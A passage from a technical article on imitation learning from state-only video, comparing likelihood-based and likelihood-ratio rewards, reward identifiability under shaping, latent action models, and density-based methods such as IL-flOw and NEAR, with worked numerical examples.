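The wind adds the same 4.61 to the surprise of both models, so it cancels, and the expert's own behaviour comes out best.

This depends on both models describing the wind correctly. Ten films contain about nine crossings, which show at most nine of the 100 views. An expert model trained on them may treat the other views as nearly impossible, while the self-model learns from practice that they are common. The imitator then gets a penalty when it crosses, and that penalty is unrelated to its choice.

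### Why the entropy of the policy is not enough

Policy entropy, unlike a self-model, does not account for the randomness of outcomes. An imitator that always crosses and one that always waits both have zero policy entropy, so adding policy entropy to the reward leaves their scores at −4.71 and −2.30. The best mixture under the likelihood reward plus policy entropy crosses only 8% of the time.

This seems to contradict the usual advice in inverse reinforcement learning. When outcomes are random, Gleave and Toyer recommend maximum causal entropy, which leaves out the entropy of the environment's transitions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls this transition entropy "bonus entropy", which draws policies towards highly random regions. If crossing and waiting had equal rewards, an agent that maximised reward plus trajectory entropy would cross 99% of the time because crossing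 has 100 outcomes.

The likelihood reward already penalizes random outcomes, and the bonus for transition entropy exactly cancels that penalty. The advice to omit the bonus is correct for a reward that rates states and actions by how desirable they are, but not for this one. When the dynamics are deterministic, there is no transition entropy and, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, the two versions of maximum-entropy IRL become identical.

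Engineers sometimes want an agent to be predictable. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) trains agents to earn the task's reward while keeping their entropy rate low, meaning that each step is easy to predict from the last. This requires learning a model of the environment. Nearly deterministic transitions produced enormous negative entropies, so the method uses the variance instead to keep training stable. The likelihood reward also favors predictability, but as an unintended side effect. With continuous observations, it is vulnerable to the same numerical problem, because a log-density has no upper limit.

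### What each reward assumes

The conditions depend on whether the imitator has to match only what the films show or the expert's actions as well:

| Reward | What it can match | Same dynamics | Deterministic outcomes | Injective dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p_D | observation sequences | yes | yes, and a deterministic expert | no |
| log p_D plus policy entropy | observation sequences | yes | yes | yes |
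| log p_D − log p_I | observation sequences | yes | no | no |
| log p_D − log p_I | sequences and actions | yes | no | yes |

The table assumes that the models are accurate and have enough history. For continuous states, policy entropy also requires the dynamics to stretch actions equally everywhere. Dynamics can be injective and still random, as in the ledge example, where every view reveals whether the agent crossed.

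Jaegle and colleagues state correctly that their objective requires neither deterministic transitions nor Markov observations. It doesn't require shared dynamics either, because the divergence is defined for any imitator dynamics. But shared dynamics guarantee that the imitator can reach zero divergence and that the terms for random transitions cancel. An imitator with a different body or environment may lose both properties. For example, suppose the imitator's wind produces only ten of the expert's 100 views. Always crossing then earns ln 0.009 − ln 0.1 ≈ −2.41, slightly less than always waiting, and the best mixture crosses 47% of the time instead of 90%.

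*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) cites a bound on the data needed for state-only imitation in environments whose random transitions have a linear structure. The number of expert samples grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The amount of practice the learner needs also grows as 1/ε², and it rises steeply with the number of features. Such bounds don't cover the gripper's ambiguity, which more data does not reduce.

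### Telling choice from chance in video

Much recent work tries to recover the missing actions from video. A *latent action model* compresses the change between two frames into a short code, then predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code is meant to represent the action. On the ledge, however, a code that allows accurate prediction has to record which of the 100 views appeared. A policy trained to produce such codes would be trained to select random outcomes, such as the wind, that the agent does not control.

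Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified version with linear networks, in which each change is the sum of the action's effect and outside noise. They proved that when these changes are unrelated to the current observation, the model reduces to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, whether the action or outside noise caused them.

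In simulations, the code captured the action first when the effects of other agents had half the action's standard deviation. When those effects had twice the action's standard deviation, the code captured them first, regardless of the code's size. Sensor-like noise spread evenly over all the observations did little harm. Labeling the actions in 1% of the data was enough to make the code follow them even when the effects of other agents were strong.

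The simulations also suggest that expert videos are poor data for learning action codes. The more predictable the policy was, the less the code contained about the action, because the model could predict the expert's next move from the current frame. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the expert is deterministic and the model can make its predictions without the code.

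Three papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues proved for linear models that the standard training objective makes the action code include irrelevant changes from the next frame, and that action labels make the code more consistent. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* points out that different actions, combined with different outside causes, can explain the same change. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of a useful action code, because the code can encode camera motion. It suggests several aids besides labels, including filming from more than one angle.

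An imitator can also separate choice from chance by practicing, because it knows its own actions. Qin and colleagues use this in their separate dynamics model. On the ledge, ten films would give a rough estimate of how often the expert crosses, while the imitator's own crossings would supply the 100 views. Practice still cannot reveal which of several equivalent actions the expert preferred. For the gripper, that requires new information about the expert, such as a few recordings with force readings.

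### When the film hides part of the state

An outcome can also look random because the film doesn't show its cause. If the expert sees a flag just outside the picture that shows the wind's direction, the expert can predict the next view but the effect model cannot. Giving the model a longer history sometimes helps, for example if the flag was visible a few frames earlier.

Some recent methods for state-only imitation are designed for such partly observed settings. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, the agent estimates its state from its whole history of observations and plans with that estimate. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) uses the same set-up to learn a barrier function, which marks off states the agent should avoid. Both compare the agent with the expert on only part of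 the state, because comparing full histories would quickly become intractable. The reward therefore does not measure how well the agent matches the expert on the rest of the state.

An older method, from Shahryari and Doshi's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017), handles a much more severe case, in which an intruder must learn a patrolling robot's route while hiding from it. The intruder sees little or nothing of the robot but can hear it move, and the sound gets louder as the robot approaches. The algorithm averages over possible paths rather than choosing the most likely one. It weights each path by how well it explains the sound and fits the current estimate of the robot's reward. It then re-estimates the reward from this average and repeats.

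The observation model includes the robot's actions as well as its position, so sound can provide information about an action that a picture would miss. If the gripper's motor hums louder when it squeezes hard, a microphone would be enough to distinguish a hard grip from a lighter one.

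## When the log-likelihood equals the expert's own reward

Under certain conditions, log p_D equals the expert's own reward plus a term that doesn't affect any decision. Instead of only copying the expert, an imitator can then use log p_D to do the task better than the expert, and sometimes to do it in a new environment.

### Potential-based shaping

The harmless term comes from *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ counts the blocks on a tower and γ = 1, the agent gains a point for each block it adds and loses one for each block it removes, so it cannot profit by adding and removing the same block for ever. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards telescope:

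Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. (Without that condition, the agent would be paid for ending with a tall tower.)

Shaping also describes what an observer cannot learn about a *soft-optimal expert*, who chooses better actions exponentially more often. At a temperature of 1, three equations define this expert:

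Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Q is the value of taking an action now and following the soft-optimal policy afterwards. V is the value of the state, which is higher when the state offers several good options. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives these equations in two ways. In the machine-learning derivation, the expert earns a bonus for the entropy of its choices. In the econometric derivation, the expert always takes the best option, but a random shock that only the expert can see changes each option's value at each step. Both derivations predict exactly the same behaviour, so recordings of the expert can't be used to distinguish them.

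Shaping lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state and lowers V(s) by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. Conversely, if two bounded rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy in one environment with the same discount factor, they differ only by shaping, a result that Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). With ten states and four actions, a reward table contains 40 free numbers, but a policy contains only 30 because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The other ten are the potentials, one for each state, and more data from the same environment will not determine them.

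### From the expert's choices to its films

Taking the logarithm of the policy gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

If each action has only one outcome, the average disappears. If the dynamics are also discrete and injective, each transition reveals its action, so the probability of the transition is the probability of the action:

log p_D(s′|s) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The likelihood reward is therefore the expert's true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the expert's value function. Random outcomes, indistinguishable actions and continuous states each break this equality, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

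Suppose the arm can carry its block to the tower by two routes, one with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1, and either route ends the episode. The value of the starting state is ln(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.313. The expert takes the better route with probability e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.731 and the other with probability 0.269. Each route's log-likelihood is its reward minus 2.313, which gives −0.313 and −1.313, so the log-likelihoods differ by 1, as the rewards do.

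Over a route with many steps, the shaping terms telescope, so without discounting, the most likely path from a given start is also the best one, as in maximum-entropy IRL. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove more generally that, when actions are recorded, a policy that is optimal for the reward log π is also optimal for the expert's true reward in the same environment. The expert in the example averages 1.73 per episode, while an imitator that always takes the most likely route gets 2. Subtracting log p_I would make the imitator reproduce the expert's 73:27 mixture and lower its average to 1.73.

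If the expert discounts later rewards, the imitator has to discount the log-likelihoods in the same way. The undiscounted log-likelihood of a whole state sequence in effect subtracts (1−γ)V(s) for every state along the way, so it undervalues paths through high-value states.

### What the temperature hides

For an expert with temperature α, the left-hand side of the formula becomes α log p_D. Routes with rewards of 4 and 2 at a temperature of 2 produce the same distribution of films as routes with rewards of 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1, so we can recover the reward from the films only as a multiple of the temperature.

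A low temperature also makes the size of a preference hard to measure. At α = 0.1, the expert takes the worse route about once in 22,000 episodes. A perfectly optimal expert never takes it, so the route's log-likelihood is minus infinity whether the route is worth 1.99 or −1,000. The films then show only which path the expert prefers. For such an expert, Lazzati and Metelli's method gives a reward of 1 to the action the expert took in each state it visited and 0 to all other actions.

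This equality depends heavily on the assumption of soft optimality. The filmed arm described earlier is predictable at rest but moves in any of four equally likely ways. Resting has the highest log-likelihood, so under soft optimality it also has the highest true return, and the expert moves only because it values variety. A more natural reading is that the arm was doing something useful that it could do in four equally good ways.

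We cannot tell from the films which reading is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, and that log π is always one such reward. The recovered reward is well defined even if the expert was not soft-optimal, but it may not be the expert's own.

### Five rewards for the same film

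Suppose a film shows a single block that is either on the table or on a tower. When it is on the table, the expert waits or places it on the tower, each with probability 0.5. When it is on the tower, the expert leaves it there with probability 0.8 and takes it off with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9. All five rewards below explain this film perfectly:

| Rule for choosing a reward | Wait | Place block | Leave on tower | Take off |
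|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Doing nothing is always worth 0 | 0 | 4.23 | 0 | −5.62 |
| Doing nothing is worth 1 on the tower, 0 on the table | 0 | −4.77 | 1 | 4.38 |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Smallest average squared reward | −0.17 | −0.56 | 0.34 | −0.65 |

The second and third rows use an *anchor action*, the standard device in econometrics, which fixes the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, because its price is known. When the anchor leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing, the formula becomes log p_D(s|s) = γV(s) − V(s), so

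V(s) = −log p_D(s|s) / (1−γ)

States where the expert seldom stays are therefore the valuable ones. Here V is 6.93 on the table and 2.23 on the tower. Placing the block has a reward of 4.23 under this anchor, although the expert is no more likely to place it than to wait. This is because the expert can't place the block again later, and the value lost exactly offsets the reward.

If the expert instead gets a reward of 1 for every step in which the block stays on the tower, placing it must have a reward of −4.77. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the model can fit any film with either anchor, but the choice of anchor can still give the reward for placing a block the wrong sign.

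The rule in the fourth row fixes the average reward in each state and is one of a broad family in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. That paper's method first fits the expert's policy, then solves a linear equation for the potential using standard policy-evaluation tools. The last row comes from *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025), which picks the reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the expert takes each action in each state. This makes the answer unique, but it may not be the expert's true reward.

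Lazzati and Metelli argue for the first row. They average all the rewards that could explain a soft-optimal expert, within bounds on the value function and on the advantage of each action, and the average is log π, up to scale and a constant. This result depends on how they weight the rewards. They reject the usual choice, a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, because it can make some policies more probable than others before any expert behavior is observed. Their weighting treats all policies equally in the original environment, which is a sensible way to represent ignorance but doesn't account for what experts usually want.

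Someone who only wants to do the task in the same environment can use any row. In all five rows, placing the block and leaving it there beats waiting forever by 4.23 in discounted reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves the general result that log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies when the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

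### What carries over to a new environment

Rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another. For example, an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5 places the block at once under the reward in the second row, but never places it under the reward in the third, because the later points for leaving the block on the tower no longer make up for the penalty of 4.77. The shaping terms contain the old discount factor, so they don't cancel under a new one.

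Shaping terms can also contain the old dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli simulated an expert that moved right a few squares on a 10-by-10 grid and then stopped. In the new grid, the arrow commands worked backwards. An agent that planned with their reward, which depends on states and actions, tended to repeat the expert's commands even though they now moved it left.

The formula for log π shows why this happens. If T(s,a) is the state to which command a led in the *old* environment, then

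log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γV(T(s,a)) − V(s)

The agent gets credit for the value of a state it no longer reaches, whereas log p_D(s′|s) contains V(s′), the value of the state it does reach. If the expert's reward depends only on the states it passes through and the discount factor is the same, log p_D is still the true reward plus shaping under the new dynamics. An agent that maximises log p_D on the reversed grid would press left to move right. A reward learned from films can therefore carry over better than one learned from recorded actions. This follows from the formula, though Lazzati and Metelli's simulations did not test it.

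The advantage disappears if the expert's reward depends on the commands. Suppose the expert avoids a long reach because it strains a weak motor. The likelihood reward then makes every agent avoid the long reach, including one with a stronger motor. The formula also doesn't cover transitions that were impossible in the old environment. If only the new arm can throw a block onto the tower, p_D for that transition is zero, and a trained model's estimate of it is only a guess.

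### Narrowing down the reward

Watching the expert in a second environment can separate its preferences about commands from its preferences about outcomes. Suppose the left button sends a block to a red tray and the right button sends it to a blue one, and the expert presses left 73% of the time. It may prefer the left button or the red tray. If the buttons' wiring is swapped, an expert that prefers the red tray will press right 73% of the time, while one that prefers the left button will still press left 73% of the time. Footage of the trays alone is enough to distinguish these cases, because the block goes to the red tray 73% of the time in the first and 27% in the second.

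Rawat and Rust report a general result of this kind, from Cao and colleagues, for rewards that depend on states and actions. If the transition probabilities of two environments differ enough, observing a soft-optimal agent in both identifies its reward up to a constant. If the reward instead depends on the states before and after each step, observing the agent under new dynamics cannot remove the shaping, but the shaping makes no difference under any dynamics unless the discount factor changes. Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that observing experts with different planning horizons reveals both the reward and the discount factor.

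An assumption about the reward can substitute for a second environment. Suppose it depends only on the current state. If the expert can move from s to either x or y, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other leaves

log p_D(x|s) − log p_D(y|s) = γ[ V(x) − V(y) ]

so the films reveal the difference in value between x and y. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, V is known up to a constant, and so is the reward.

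The film of the block fails this test. When the block is on the table, the expert is equally likely to wait or place it, so the two states should have the same value. When the block is on the tower, the expert is four times as likely to leave it there as to remove it, so the tower's value would have to be higher by ln 4 / 0.9 ≈ 1.54. No reward that depends only on the current state can explain both facts.

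The chain of comparisons can also break. An agent that moves exactly one square horizontally or vertically at every step on a chessboard always changes colour. It never chooses between a black square and a white one, so we cannot learn from its state sequences how the two colours compare. Letting the agent stay where it is would fix this.

Kang finds that *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, whose discriminator is built from a reward and a potential, needs the same conditions. It recovers a reward if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are connected in this way and training reaches its ideal end point. At that point, the discriminator's learned score equals log π, which a model fitted directly to the expert's choices would also provide, so the adversarial training adds no information about the reward.

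### Random outcomes: linearly solvable control

Another set of assumptions allows an observer to recover costs from state transitions alone even when outcomes are random. In *linearly solvable control*, a framework associated with Emanuel Todorov, the system has *passive dynamics*, p₀(x′|x), which describe what happens when nobody controls it. The expert does not choose from a list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and pays for changing them. At each step it pays a state cost q(x) plus the KL divergence between its chosen probabilities and the passive ones. Without discounting, the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards is

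v(x) = min over p of { q(x) + KL(p‖p₀) + E_p[v(x′)] }

The best choice multiplies each passive probability by exp(−v(x′)) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

log p_D(x′|x) − log p₀(x′|x) = −q(x) + v(x) − v(x′)

The left-hand side needs no actions. The right-hand side is the negative of the state cost plus shaping, with −v as the potential.

Suppose a block on a vibrating table slides left or right with equal probability if nobody touches it, and the expert steers it right 80% of the time. As with the red and blue blocks, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, so the expert's future costs are 1.39 lower when the block is on the right than when it is on the left. The KL divergence of 0.19 is now the cost of steering at each step.

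Dividing by the passive dynamics also removes the penalty for chance that made the imitator wait on the windy ledge. Suppose an uncontrolled agent would cross half the time and meet the same 100 views. The log-ratio for each view is then ln(0.009/0.005) ≈ 0.59, and for waiting it is ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61. Crossing has the higher log-ratio however many views there are.

The likelihood-ratio reward has a natural meaning in this framework, because it splits into two differences:

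log p_D − log p_I = [ log p_D − log p₀ ] − [ log p_I − log p₀ ]

The left bracket is the negative of the expert's state cost plus shaping. The average of the right bracket is the imitator's own control cost. An imitator that maximises the likelihood-ratio reward therefore solves the expert's original problem. But only the left bracket remains informative once the imitator has succeeded, so it is the one to keep as a description of the task.

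Belomestny and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses logistic regression to estimate the log-ratio of expert to passive dynamics. The regression works like a discriminator, except that its comparison data come from the uncontrolled system and do not change as the imitator improves.

The weak point is the form of the control cost, which assumes that the expert could have made any possible outcome more likely at a higher control cost. The expert on the ledge can decide whether to cross but not which view it will meet. If one view is dangerous and the expert cannot avoid it, that view appears in the films as often as it would under the passive dynamics, and the method assigns it no penalty. The method also requires a record of how the system behaves when nobody controls it, which is easy to get for a block on a vibrating table but much less clear for a person cooking.

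### How much data a reward needs

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights and the avoidable part of the KL divergence between the expert's and the imitator's trajectories both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert episodes. Previous guarantees for IRL shrank as 1/√n, so making the bound ten times smaller took a hundred times as many episodes instead of ten times as many. The result doesn't require the expert to visit every state, and it holds even if no weighting of the features fits the expert exactly.

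Without a list of features, the number of state variables strongly affects how much data is needed. Belomestny and colleagues assume only that the soft Q function is smooth. For N recorded steps, d state variables and smoothness β (roughly, how many times the function can be differentiated), the squared error of their reward shrinks approximately as N to the power −2β/(d+2β). With β = 2, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data for two state variables and about 13 times as much for 11. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on N, apart from logarithmic factors.

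Rare actions also increase the number of expert episodes needed, because a small absolute error in a small probability causes a large error in its logarithm. Lazzati and Metelli's bound on the number of episodes grows in proportion to 1/π_min, where π_min is the probability of the expert's rarest action. All these results assume recorded actions, so they apply to films only if every transition reveals its action.

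### Rewards inside diffusion policies

A *diffusion policy* learns to turn random noise into an expert-like action through small corrections. In doing so, it learns the score, the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that, for a soft-optimal expert with temperature α, the score is also the gradient of Q divided by α, because V does not depend on the action. A policy trained only to imitate therefore contains information about what the expert values.

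An ordinary diffusion network outputs a direction for each action, and these directions may not be the gradient of any function. Following them could imply that action A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Ji and colleagues' method, EnergyFlow, rules this out by learning an energy for each state and action and computing the directions from its gradient. This restriction did not hurt imitation in five simulated manipulation tasks, where EnergyFlow succeeded in 93.8% of trials, compared with 91.2% for the standard diffusion policy.

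The score determines the energy only up to a constant that can differ between states, so the energy ranks actions correctly within a state but can't be used to compare actions in different states. As Ji and colleagues note, an arbitrary offset c(s) is generally not potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. If the offset happens to be large wherever the gripper is closed, the agent will be rewarded for keeping it closed. A normalised log-probability avoids this problem because the probabilities must sum to one in each state, which fixes the offset. Similarly, if a video model supplies log p_D(s′|s) only up to a constant for each s, its output is no longer a reward plus shaping.

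Ji and colleagues dealt with the offset by subtracting the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. They trained agents for 200,000 steps on two simulated manipulation tasks. Learning stalled early when the reward was the raw energy, but agents trained on the centred version came close to the success of those trained on a hand-designed dense reward. Adding the task's success signal to the centred version gave the best results.

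Centring makes the reward useful, but it does not in general recover the expert's reward. For the film of the block, with both choices weighted equally, the centred reward would be 0 for waiting and for placing, 0.69 for leaving the block on the tower and −0.69 for taking it off. Placing the block and leaving it there would then beat waiting by 6.24 instead of the correct 4.23. The agent would still make the right choice here, but it would get too much credit for being in a state where the expert has a strong preference. The improvement from centring seems to come from removing the arbitrary offsets. Ji and colleagues instead attribute it to the centred reward being based on state transitions rather than state density, but their formula contains only one state and its actions.

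### Rewards inside language models

Text meets the conditions on the dynamics exactly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Transitions are therefore deterministic, and the action can be recovered from the next state. If the writers were soft-optimal at a temperature of 1, a perfect language model's log-probability for a token would equal the writers' reward for that token plus a shaping term.

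The link also holds for training. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of the candidate policies, multiplied by the temperature. The equivalence holds for finite data as well as in the limit. Language models learn to predict the next token by maximum likelihood, so ordinary pretraining is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning. This is a mathematical identity, so it is not evidence that people write soft-optimally. If a mistake appears in more documents than the correct answer, the mistake has the higher implied reward.

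Without discounting, the log-probability of a complete answer equals its total reward minus the value of the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt with log-probabilities of −20 and −22 therefore differ in total reward by 2. Log-probabilities cannot be used to compare the total rewards of answers to different prompts, because the values of the prompts are unknown.

The log-probability also doesn't show which part of an answer earned the reward. Every text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so we can compare only the alternatives for a single token and can't chain comparisons to connect states, as we could on a grid. A writer who cares only about the conclusion of a proof and one who values every step can produce exactly the same distribution of texts.

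## Rewards for behaviour the expert never showed

Early in training, an imitator behaves nothing like the expert. A robot arm may knock the tower over, or a humanoid may lie on the floor. The expert model has to score these attempts even though the expert videos show nothing similar, and the imitator improves only if a slightly better attempt earns a slightly higher reward.

### Cliffs, plateaus and thin surfaces

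Suppose the expert places blocks around a mark with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the expert model is a bell curve of the same width. The log-density d mm from the mark is then d²/2 lower than at the peak. A block 2 mm off reduces the reward by 2, while one 100 mm off reduces it by 5,000, which outweighs everything else in the episode. A cut-off like the one Boborzi and colleagues used prevents such extremes but makes the reward constant far from the mark. If the reduction is capped at 15, all positions beyond about 5.5 mm get the same reward, so an imitator that improves from 100 mm to 50 mm gets no increase in reward.

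Discriminators also create plateaus in the reward. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) paused a simulated humanoid's training at several points and retrained the discriminator on the motions the humanoid was then producing. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and its output for those motions dropped to almost zero, leaving the humanoid little to learn from.

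A density also requires data that fill some volume, and a robot's transitions often do not. From any one state, Hopper's possible next states lie on a three-dimensional surface inside an 11-dimensional space. A flexible model can keep narrowing its distribution around this surface, and each tenfold narrowing in the eight directions off the surface adds 8 × ln 10 ≈ 18 to the log-density of every expert transition. This gain has no limit and is unrelated to which movements the expert prefers. If the model's surface is slightly misplaced, an ordinary movement by the imitator can receive an enormous penalty.

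### High likelihoods for unfamiliar inputs

A model can also give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2019. Their model was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a later measurement in which the house number had the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs.

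Several explanations have some support. Images with little detail tend to get high likelihoods, and some models learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows. Even a perfect model's likelihoods can be misleading, because a density depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose the expert's gripper opens to any width between 1 and 10 cm with equal probability. If the data record the logarithm of the width, the density at 10 cm is ten times the density at 1 cm, so the likelihood reward is 2.3 higher at 10 cm. The likelihood-ratio reward doesn't have this fault, because a change of encoding multiplies p_D and p_I by the same factor.

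The problem seems to be much rarer outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon fitted density models to 47 data tables and tested whether abnormal rows got lower likelihoods than normal ones. On average, they did in 86% of pairs of one normal and one abnormal row. This was the best result among 14 detection methods, and there was no table on which most of the other methods clearly beat the density model. Kim, Phee and Yoon attribute the difference from images to weaker correlations and fewer dimensions. Most of the tables had under 100 columns, whereas a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers.

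A robot's joint readings are closer in size to tabular data. The Control Suite's humanoid, for example, has 67 readings. But the laws of motion make those readings strongly dependent on one another, so the finding is only partly reassuring. Rewarding is also harder than detecting, because an imitator searches for high scores while a detector only scores the inputs it is given. A single strange posture with a high likelihood may be enough to spoil the imitator's training.

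*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) proposes a remedy for images. It perturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar examples. This restores the expected order of likelihoods, even when the density model receives only noise instead of the image. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the measure of resemblance.

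### Blurring the expert's data

The usual treatment is to add random noise to the expert's data before fitting the model. With noise of standard deviation σ, the model learns a blurred distribution:

q_σ(x′) = E_D[ N(x′; x, σ²) ]

Here N is a bell curve centred on the expert's data point x. The blurred distribution fills the whole space, so it has an ordinary density that is above zero everywhere. The noise also gives the model examples from outside the films.

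With 50 mm of noise, the block that is 100 mm off loses 2 instead of 5,000, and moving it to 90 mm regains 0.38. But moving a block from 2 mm off to the exact mark gains less than 0.001, so the imitator has almost no reason to be precise. Too much noise can also create false peaks. If the expert passes 40 mm to the left or right of an obstacle, 50 mm of noise merges the two routes into a single peak centred on the obstacle.

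A beginner therefore needs a wide blur and an advanced imitator a narrow one.

### Letting the agent choose the blur

In IL-flOw, the method of Chang and colleagues, the agent sets the blur itself. The expert model is a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network f that turns data into a variable z with a simple bell-curve distribution. The density of the data follows exactly:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

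The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For each expert transition, Chang and colleagues draw a noise level h between 0 and 4.5, add noise of that size to both states, and train the flow to predict the noisy next state from the noisy current state and h. During practice, the agent's action includes one extra number, the h at which the flow scores the transition.

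A bell curve of width w shows why the agent should choose its blur sensibly. The log-density at distance d is −ln w − d²/(2w²) plus a constant, which is highest when w = d. The agent therefore gains by choosing a wide blur when it is far from the expert's behaviour and a narrow one when it is close. With the best choice, the reward is −ln d plus a constant, so halving the distance adds 0.69 to the reward whether the block starts 100 mm or 10 mm off. This removes both the cliff and the plateau. However, the reward is no longer the log-likelihood under any single distribution, so the argument from sequence matching applies only at h = 0.

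On Walker2d, IL-flOw already had a large lead with ten demonstrations, scoring 4,066 against 1,859 for the best of four baselines. HalfCheetah with ten demonstrations is the exception to the paper's claim of beating every baseline, as IL-flOw scored 8,043 and the best baseline 8,123. With 20 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, IL-flOw scored 11,552, above the expert's 11,340, while the best baseline reached 8,432. These scores are averages over three training runs. They are good evidence for a fixed density reward, but Chang and colleagues report no run without the adjustable noise, so it is unclear how much the noise contributed.

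### NEAR: learning the slope instead of the density

Diwan and colleagues avoid computing densities. Their method, NEAR, uses *denoising score matching*. Take an expert transition x, made up of two successive states, and add noise to get x′. Then train a network e so that its gradient at x′ matches (x − x′)/σ², which points back to the original. Many expert transitions could have produced the same x′, so the best possible prediction is the average direction back. That average is exactly the score of the blurred distribution:

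∇e(x′) = ∇log q_σ(x′)

So e is the negative energy, which equals the blurred log-density up to a constant. Because x is a whole transition, this unknown constant depends only on the noise level, so the agent can compare rewards across states. The energies that Ji and colleagues took from diffusion policies could not be compared this way.

NEAR uses 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01, each a fixed fraction of the one before. The agent starts training with the reward for the highest level. When its average reward rises by a set percentage, the reward switches to the next lower level, and if the average falls by the same percentage, it switches back.

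NEAR's reward measures closeness to the expert's transitions, without subtracting a self-model. The policy's randomness is also fixed, so nothing in the objective encourages variety. NEAR is therefore a blurred likelihood reward for pairs of states, and it shares the weaknesses of such rewards. Diwan and colleagues found, for instance, that imitators tend to settle on poor behaviour if the recordings contain each movement and its reverse equally often. For the same reason, an arm could earn high reward by jittering in the middle of its sweep.

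The NEAR paper compares its method with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a leading discriminator method for simulated characters, on human motion-capture recordings. Pose error is the average distance between the imitator's and the expert's body positions, after alignment in time. The smoothness score should be close to the expert's.

| Motion (number of clips) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, expert |
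|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.5 | −8.8 | −5.4 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.2 | −9.7 | −3.8 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.9 | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.6 | −8.1 | −12.3 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.7 | −13.8 | −4.7 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.6 | −3.2 | −3.4 |

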